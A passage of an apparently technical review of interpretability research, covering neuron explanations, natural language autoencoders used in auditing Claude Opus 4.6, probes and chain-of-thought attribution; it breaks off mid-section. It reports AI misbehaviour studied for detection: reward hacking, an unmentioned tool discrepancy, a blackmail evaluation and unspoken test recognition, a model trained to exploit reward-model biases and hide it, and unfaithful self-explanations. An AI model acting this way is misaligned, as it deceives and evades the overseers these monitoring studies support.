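The retraining experiment is the strongest part of the case because it changes the architecture while keeping the number of neurons fixed. It shows that a shortage of neurons was not the cause of messy neurons in one image classifier. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an even older classifier, combinations of neurons gave better explanations than single neurons. This fits Cammarata's view that older designs were messy, but it also means that a network may or may not have clean neurons.

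The figure of 90 percent is much less certain, as Cammarata says. It depends on the cut-off for weak activations and on what counts as one job. Recursive generalization adds to the uncertainty, because a patient enough reader can find a chain of associations between almost any two texts. The "diy" chain is convincing because Cammarata watched neurons grow during training, but a chain that someone constructs afterwards deserves less trust.

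### A smaller share but a larger number

Goodfire's figure for weak activations came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs on each token rose about twentyfold:

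| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

A list of 286,000 neurons is useless to a human reader, even if every label is accurate. But the number overstates how hard it is to explain a single answer. Those neurons preserve the model's predictions in general, including its grammar and its choice among thousands of words. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to explain why a model favors one verb form over another. They also ranked neurons by their effect on the output, whereas Goodfire ranked them by activation, and a strongly active neuron can have little effect.

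Inneratom-ai also qualify Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent for the share of neurons kept. Goodfire left the shared expert untouched, and counting its neurons raises the share to about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together shows that the model needs 12 percent of them to stay within the same loss. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective. Inneratom-ai have not yet run that check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

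The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of model. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, would like neuron descriptions tested on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on system prompts, and on attempts to get around a model's safeguards. An explanation should predict more about the model's behaviour than a reader could guess from the prompt. Claude's transcoder did badly on unusual text, such as the scrambled request for malware. A neuron description based on ordinary text could fail in the same places, and there would be no error term to show it.

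### Where the two sides disagree

The essay drew sharp criticism within days. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work, and objected that the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda, whose patching work appeared earlier, found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall outlook much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that the importance of combinations of neurons is still an open question.

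Potts's first complaint was fair in October, but the November studies have since provided experiments, at least for the claim that neurons have few functions. His second complaint is still fair.

Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent describe different things. Cammarata estimates how many neurons have one main job, while Hilton's figure refers to how much of the model's computation anyone understands. Even a complete and correct list of what each neuron does would not explain how 286,000 neurons combine to produce a word. A reader can therefore accept both numbers, though neither is precise.

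Another reason that researchers who found neurons unreadable in 2023 disagree with those who find them readable now is that they were partly applying different tests of whether a neuron is "monosemantic", or has a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria in use, including that a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs and that it plays a single causal role, and a unit can meet one without meeting the others. The John neuron fails the first because it responds to both passwords and Gospels, but it comes close to meeting the second.

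Polysemanticity also differs from superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron responds to both concepts, so both neurons are polysemantic. But there are as many neurons as concepts and the directions are perpendicular, so nothing is in superposition.

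Conversely, the residual stream could contain superposition even if every neuron had a single clear function. Llama's 32 layers contain 458,752 neurons, and each adds its own vector to a stream with only 4,096 entries. At most 4,096 directions can be mutually perpendicular, so many of these vectors must overlap. Neurons with single functions would therefore not eliminate the kind of interference that Ameisen and colleagues found between learned features.

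Researchers still disagree about why some neurons look mixed. If the cause is a shortage of neurons, separating the concepts requires a second, trained model, but if it is an old architecture or a chain of related meanings, researchers can study the network directly. Evidence from InceptionV1 supports Cammarata's view. In a comparable experiment on language models, Elhage and colleagues found that changing the nonlinear function in the MLPs made a substantially larger share of neurons interpretable than in otherwise similar models (*Softmax Linear Units*, 2022), although they cautioned that the change might have hidden other concepts more deeply. Cammarata's evidence on language models depends more on what people and AI judges consider related. Inneratom-ai plan a labelling study to test the 90 percent figure.

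There is also disagreement about how much explaining single neurons helps. Cammarata expects that understanding whole networks may be far more feasible than researchers had feared. The rising number of neurons in the table is more direct evidence against that view than any dispute over labels.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

One way to try to settle the practical question is to use neurons for a job that already has good tools. In the second part of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. Neither method involved any training.

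The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons may have trailed trained methods only at detection because a trained classifier can combine weak evidence from the whole stream, which a few neurons cannot match, while steering needs only a direction that later layers respond to, which w provides.

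Neurons also make it easier to find what changed when a model is trained further. The new version has the same neurons as the old one, so an auditor can compare them one by one. Comparing learned features would require a dictionary that fits both models. Shone and Dunlap report that comparing neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in test models.

They also applied it to "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The models gave worse answers because of new mechanisms resembling backdoors, which change a model's behaviour when a trigger is present. As with the edit that put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a wrong answer didn't show that the model had lost the original fact.

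## The audit of Claude Opus 4.6: putting one activation into words

The residual stream differs at every token, so researchers can't label it once and reuse the label, as they can with a neuron's fixed output vector. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited the model with a tool that turns the stream at one token position into a few short paragraphs of English.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool and the audit. The tool helped the researchers find out why the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and its output suggested that the model often recognised tests without saying so. Its explanations also contained many made-up details.

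### Linear probes and activation oracles

The simplest reader of activations is a linear probe, which computes one weighted sum:

score = w · h + b

h is the activation, and researchers fit w and b to labelled examples. One way to get w is to average the activations from examples that have some property and subtract the average from examples that lack it. Suppose activations have two entries and average (3, 1) on code that cheats and (1, 1) on code that doesn't. The difference, (2, 0), is w. At the midpoint between the averages, (2, 1), w · h is 4, so b is set to −4 to make the score there zero. A new activation of (2.8, 4) scores 5.6 − 4 = 1.6, which is above zero, so the probe classes it as cheating.

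Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task through a shortcut, such as copying the answer key. Goodfire used simple synthetic code examples to find a direction for reward hacking, then checked which internet texts scored highest on it. One of these texts described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests, which suggests the direction represents more than a pattern in code. The probes also caught cheating that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed.

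A probe needs only one dot product per token, but it detects only the property researchers fitted it to detect. Its accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information, since a probe could identify a user's native language perfectly from a direction that no later layer uses.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation. To get training data, researchers take activations from conversations where they know what shaped the reply, such as an instruction to bring in quantum mechanics, and write questions with known answers. This limits training to properties researchers can already check. The oracle can also use cues in the question to invent an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10 percent in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a model's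 response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

Those two tools don't help much if nobody knows what to ask. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders don't need a question, but they can describe an activation only as a mixture of tokens or learned features from a fixed list.

### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector. The program replaces the embedding of a placeholder token in this prompt with the activation h, suitably scaled. The verbalizer then writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens, without access to the text that produced the activation.

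The second model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation h. If h came from layer 40, the reconstructor keeps only the first 40 layers and applies a learned linear map to their output at the last token. For most of the Claude experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activations from about two thirds of the way through the model.

Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

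L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

AR stands for the reconstructor. To report the result on a common scale, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

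The verbalizer writes nonsense at first, because it is a copy of Claude, which has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

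Both models then train to reduce the reconstruction error. The reconstructor uses ordinary gradient descent, while the verbalizer uses reinforcement learning because its output is sampled words and gradients can't pass through the sampling. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

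Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

### What keeps the text readable

The loss doesn't require the verbalizer's text to be in English or to be true. The two models could develop a code in which a meaningless string of words stood for a legal contract, and the reconstruction would be just as good. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The warm start prevents this at the beginning, and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model's word choices helps prevent it later.

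To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly. These changes would have broken a code that depended on exact wording or order, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The writing got steadily worse during training, since nothing rewarded its quality.

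The verbalizer could also copy out the original text instead of describing the activation, and the reconstructor could then recompute the activation from that text. The verbalizer sometimes quotes a sentence word for word, but it cannot always copy the whole text because many of the training texts are longer than the descriptions.

Training protects the readability of the verbalizer's text more than its truth. It doesn't penalize a false sentence if the reconstructor turns that sentence into the right vector. For example, when a passage is about Korean royal records, naming a chronicle that the passage never mentions may bring the reconstruction closer to the original activation.

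The loss also does not depend on how the model uses an activation. Suppose 95 percent of the variance in h reflects the topic of the text and 5 percent determines whether the model answers yes or no. A description that covers only the topic gets an FVE of 0.95, although it omits the part that determines the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests, in which they knew what an activation should contain, to check whether the descriptions became more informative during training. Scores improved for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly, as when the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent on one classification test. That autoencoder had a lower FVE than the other two but did best on four of the five tests, so FVE is more useful for following one training run than for comparing models.

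### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Lindsey and colleagues had found with attribution graphs that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model represents possible rhyme words at the end of that line, before it writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the same line and put the activation at the line break into words. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending.

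They then tested whether this plan affected what the model wrote. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results is a steering vector:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

Taking the difference also removes any reconstruction error that the two versions share. The researchers added this vector to the stream at the line break, with its length set to a fraction α of the activation's own:

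h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". An α of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation, which is a large change, so some damage is unsurprising.

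A stricter test replaces the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, as in activation patching. This replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when the researchers used the layer where the earlier work had located the plan. They may have read Opus at the wrong layer, or its plan may be spread over several tokens.

The rhyme experiment has another weakness. The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the vector might make "mouse" more likely everywhere, whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token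 in the formula and steered with the difference. This made the model give odd numbers much more often than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

The edit did not mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so the steering probably changed how the model represented the reward. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on the size of the reward and on small numerical details, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

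### What the activation contains and what the model used

Without an intervention like these, a description can at best show what an activation contains, not which part of that content later layers used or how earlier layers produced it. In the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used descriptions mainly to form hypotheses, which they then tested in other ways.

In one case, the user told Opus 4.6 to run code to solve a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote, not that it had planned to deceive.

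An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. A learned feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a feature for the tool's 492 when the model answered. The description showed that both numbers were available, and the graph estimated how much each contributed to the answer.

The verbalizer is a full language model, so it might also add a conclusion that follows from the activation but that the audited model never drew. For example, if an activation represented only an engineer, a secret affair and a planned shutdown, a copy of Claude could infer that this was an artificial test. A linear probe has much less capacity for inference, although it can still detect a correlated property by mistake.

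### Answers in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. In one case, a user in distress mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" probably didn't cause the switch, because the descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

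They searched the descriptions from five such conversations, each with a different language, for language names. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This makes it unlikely that the verbalizer was inserting languages at random.

The model seemed to persistently treat the user as "really" a speaker of another language. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

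The descriptions gave the researchers a good idea of what to search for, but the evidence about the cause came from the training data.

### Recognising a test

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair, and the researchers check whether it blackmails him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

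To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and had another model check each description for references to being evaluated. One positive description was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades matched the model's 97 percent of the time.

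The autoencoder flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16 percent on a test of whether the model destroys files while coding. The rate for ordinary conversations on claude.ai was below 1 percent.

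The low rate on ordinary conversations matters because flagging a transcript for any one of 50 descriptions could easily produce false alarms. If each description had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a false alarm, about 40 percent of transcripts would be flagged. In a separate check of 50 of Anthropic's internal coding sessions, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

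Nobody can directly observe whether a model thinks it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect this. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested increased the number of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it the other way reduced it. They also had Claude make the prompts for 11 evaluations more realistic. For example, it turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The rate of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

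These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but "awareness" may be too strong for some of it. The grader counted descriptions such as "Consistent with swebench task format", and a model can recognise the format of SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, without acting any differently. The blackmail description is closer to an actual suspicion. The flag does not show that the recognition changed the model's behaviour in either case.

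The percentages also don't measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test. On the blackmail evaluation, the autoencoder flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own text did. The fifty sampled tokens are a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, and even the descriptions of tokens next to an explicit mention of the test often didn't mention it.

### An audit with a known answer

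Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the tool on a model that other researchers had given a hidden motive. Those researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's responses during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and conceal this.

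An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to work out what caused this model's odd habits. It succeeded only if it found that the model had learned about the biases of reward models. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts when it had the autoencoder but no access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in less than 3 percent of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

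That is a large relative improvement, but the agent still failed about six times out of seven. The autoencoder mainly helped the agent connect a habit it had already noticed, such as the chocolate, to reward models. It did not significantly help the agent find more of the individual habits. When the agent could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, it often found them almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no advantage.

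The researchers had also changed the grading rules of an earlier version of this test to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They did this because the old rules had undervalued it, but the change probably favours their tool.

The autoencoder's training texts did not include the invented documents, yet some descriptions named the Oxford study. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights contained the information, and the descriptions may have come from those weights instead of the activation. A comparison across layers suggests this is not the full explanation, because an autoencoder for a later layer produced descriptions that mentioned specific biases but not reward models, although it presumably contained the same information. The source makes little difference to an auditor as long as the motive comes to light, but it matters a great deal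 when explaining one forward pass, since the explanation has to describe what the activation contained.

### Invented details

The researchers use the term confabulation for anything in a description that the text does not support. The descriptions for the couplet about the rabbit contained several examples. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt.

To study this systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that the text could confirm or refute. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers sorted claims by how specific they were:

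| Kind of claim | Example, from a text on Korean history |
|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns records of the Joseon dynasty |
| Named thing | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation |

Claims about themes were right more often than claims about specifics. Most false claims were still related to the subject. For example, in one description the verbalizer named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of the Joseon dynasty, although the passage did not refer to it.

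The warm start may be partly responsible. Opus 4.5 had the whole text when it wrote its summaries, and its instructions encouraged it to include examples from the text. The verbalizer learned to write in the same style from a single vector. If the vector represents "Korean court history" but not the exact words, the verbalizer has to leave the example out or make one up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested two ways of telling true claims from false ones. The first was to check whether a claim was repeated. They generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true. Repetition is useful evidence, but the ten descriptions are not independent. Neighbouring activations are similar and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it can repeat a mistake.

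The second test uses the reconstructor. If a claim reflects the activation, deleting it from the description should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the subject worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims, as one would expect if a partly correct claim still helps the reconstructor. The test is too noisy to show much about a single claim.

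Anyone with the original text can catch an invented quotation, but there is no such check for a claim that the model was planning to avoid detection. A heuristic that works for facts about the text may not work for claims about the model's computation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026), who host public versions of the tool for two open models on the website Neuronpedia, ask other researchers for reliable benchmarks that are hard to game.

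### Monitors in production

In May 2026, Anthropic considered the autoencoders impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. The description of each activation is about 500 tokens long, so explaining one forward pass of the audited model takes about 500 passes of the verbalizer. Explaining a full 10,000-token transcript would require generating about five million tokens.

By December the need for such monitors had grown. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey adds that these tools are not yet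 reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A probe costs little to run on every token, but it can detect only problems that someone has anticipated. A verbalizer can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, but reading only a sample of tokens to save money can miss them. This happened in the blackmail test, even when the model's suspicion appeared in its written output.

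## A chain of written reasoning: explaining an answer made over many passes

When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, it answers 95. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", which also traces the Dallas prompt, presents a graph of learned features for this sum and finds two parallel routes. One route estimates the size of the result. In it, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 feed a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 feeding a feature for sums ending in 5. If the first route narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the only possibility ending in 5 is 95.

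The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in schools, adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph for the same conversation showed the two parallel routes. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to add through whatever weight changes lowered the loss, so the explanation need not match the method.

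The network's computation, the text that later passes take as input, and the model's report about itself are therefore three different things. Here the model wrote its report after "95", so the report cannot have affected the answer. If the model had written the same words first, as a chain of thought, every later pass would have taken them as input, and the carried 1 might have helped produce the 95.

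A chain of thought can still misdescribe where its steps came from. In another test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user mentioned getting 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but according to the graph, it had got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to match. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model working out the square root of 64, and its answer stayed correct whatever the user suggested.

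### Influence through generated text

Suppose a word problem begins with Anna having 12 apples. The model writes "12 − 5 = 7" and uses the 7 in later steps. An input attribution for the final answer will probably give a lot of credit to the line with the 7 and little to the sentence about the apples, because the last pass no longer needs that sentence.

Many researchers make this worse by keeping only the scores for the prompt and adding them up over the tokens they want to explain. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call this row attribution. It ignores the prompt's indirect influence through earlier generated text, which their alternative, CAGE, traces.

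CAGE first applies an ordinary attribution method to each generated token, scoring all the tokens before it. In practice, Walker and Ewetz score whole sentences to save computation. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the scores leading into each sentence add up to 1. For a prompt of two sentences, one reasoning step and an answer, the result might be:

| Influence on | First prompt sentence | Second prompt sentence | Reasoning step |
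|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Row attribution uses only the 0.1 and the 0.4, so the second sentence looks four times as important as the first. CAGE adds the paths through the reasoning step, which gives the first sentence 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the second 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so they are equally important. For longer chains, CAGE sums paths of every length with the matrix formula that ranked the features in the Dallas graph, but the nodes are now pieces of text from many passes. The number of paths is finite because text can influence only what comes after it.

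The scaling sets an earlier sentence's score to zero if that sentence made the final answer less likely, so the graph can't show that the model reached an answer in spite of something it had written. It also makes each generated sentence pass on a total credit of exactly 1, even if the model would have written that sentence after almost any prompt. Walker and Ewetz report that dropping either rule made the scores less faithful. They describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence, not as an account of the network's internal computation.

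They tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using scores from five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients. In the deletion test, they replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and recorded how quickly the probability of the original output fell. In the coverage test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and counted how many of the original sentences got between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit.

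| Test | Comparisons in which CAGE beat row attribution | Average gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, arithmetic problems | 17 of 20 | 40% | 134% |
| Deletion, arithmetic problems | 40 of 40 | 16% | 37% |
| Deletion, fact listing and multi-step questions | 40 of 40 | 11% | 30% |

Walker and Ewetz report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40 percent, but that figure comes from the coverage test. Coverage measures agreement with a person's view of which sentences matter, and it assumes that the model relied on those sentences about equally. Even with CAGE, the scores covered less than half of the original sentences in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The deletion tests measure faithfulness more directly and show smaller gains. Still, CAGE won all 80 deletion comparisons, which is good evidence that the generated text carries some of the prompt's influence.

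### Scores compared with chance

These tests compare two ways of using the same scores, but they don't show whether the scores are accurate. CAGE also multiplies the scores along paths, which can compound their errors.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), Huang and Chan examined such scores for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Like all the language models discussed here, these are decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right. An existing test of faithfulness keeps each input word with a probability equal to its score, erases the rest, and measures how close the model's output stays to the original. Huang and Chan noticed that a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more words, which preserves the output better regardless of which words they are. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average,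 while the plain gradient kept 21, and the random scores did better on the test, 0.132 against 0.087.

To correct this, they raise every score to a power chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the words. For example, squaring scores of 0.8 and 0.4 gives 0.64 and 0.16, which lowers the expected share from 60 to 40 percent without changing the order of the scores.

After this correction, most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan also ran the test in reverse, erasing the high-scoring words and measuring how much the output changed. Averaged over five datasets, the plain gradient then did slightly worse than random scores on Mistral, as did raw attention weights on Llama. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words wrongly or the models need a lot of context for these tasks.

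The flaw they found should not affect CAGE's deletion tests, which remove sentences by rank and so remove the same number for both methods. But their results are a reason to include random scores in every such comparison.

### Resampling a sentence

All the scores so far describe the text the model happened to write. If one sentence had been different, the model might then have written a different argument. A gradient computed on the original text can't be used to detect this, because gradients don't pass through the random draw that picks each token.

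Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of a sentence by letting the model write the rest again. They cut the chain of thought just before the sentence and generated 100 continuations, then cut it just after the sentence and generated 100 more. If the sentence matters, the final answers in the two sets should differ. They discarded continuations from the first set that began with a sentence of similar meaning, since these say little about what happens without it. The importance of sentence S is then

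importance(S) = D_KL(answers without S ‖ answers with S)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose 80 percent of the continuations without the sentence end in the answer 20 and the rest in 19, while with the sentence 30 percent end in 20 and 70 percent in 19. The sentence's importance is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53.

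They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each problem. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

The most important sentences were usually ones in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step, rather than ones that carried out calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first took a shortcut, multiplying five digits by four bits each to get 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three bits. In the 13th sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations with the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. The conversion took many more sentences, but most of that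 work followed from the plan.

An older method interrupts the chain and forces the model to answer immediately. By that measure, calculations are the most important sentences, and the 13th sentence appears to have no effect, because the model hasn't yet done the arithmetic its plan requires. Forcing an answer shows what the model can conclude from the text so far, while resampling shows where the text is likely to lead.

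Resampling works without access to the weights, as long as the model can continue a partial chain of thought. But it takes a lot of compute: a chain of 144 sentences needs 14,400 continuations, even though the set generated after one sentence also serves as the set before the next. Bogdan and colleagues reduced this number by ignoring sentences after the point where over 98 percent of continuations gave the same answer.

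The method also measures only a sentence's total effect, including its influence through later sentences. To estimate direct effects, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The results had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. This pattern makes sense because direct and total effects should differ more over longer distances. However, blocking attention creates conditions that didn't occur in training, which could also lower the agreement.

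A model may also write the removed sentence again later. If the decision to convert to decimal reappears two sentences after the cut, removing the original will seem to have little effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore resamples repeatedly, removing the content each time it reappears, and counts how many removals it takes before the content stops reappearing. This count is the sentence's "resilience".

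Neither version tests whether a sentence is true. In the cosine example, resampling might show that the written 0.8 strongly affects the final answer, but it would not show that the 0.8 came from the user's suggestion unless someone also changed the suggestion.

### Asking the model what it relied on

Users usually see only the answer, perhaps with a statement of its sources, and not these measurements. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such statements are correct.

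Suppose a user suggests that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and the model answers "Sydney". The researchers ask the question four more times without the suggestion. If "Sydney" comes up at most once, they call the suggestion influential. If it comes up three or four times, the model would have given that answer anyway, so they call the suggestion non-influential. They leave cases with exactly two matches unscored. They also call a suggestion non-influential if the model doesn't follow it.

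A model makes an omission error when it doesn't name an influential source, and a false attribution when it names a non-influential one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of influential sources that the model names and the share of non-influential ones that it leaves out. A model scores 0.5 if it always names the source or never names it.

Eleven leading models had balanced accuracies between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Nine of them each named at most 31 percent of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini named 71 percent of the influential suggestions but also 65 percent of the non-influential ones, so users could learn little from its statements about whether a suggestion had mattered. GPT-5.5 did better, naming 55 percent of the influential suggestions and 23 percent of the non-influential ones, for a balanced accuracy of (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66.

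Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models to do this, with a method they call CREDIT. Each model answers questions and ends with a line stating what it relied on. The removal test shows whether that line is right, and a program rewrites the line to match the test result while leaving the reasoning and the answer alone. The model then trains on its own corrected responses. For Qwen3-8B, the results on user suggestions were:

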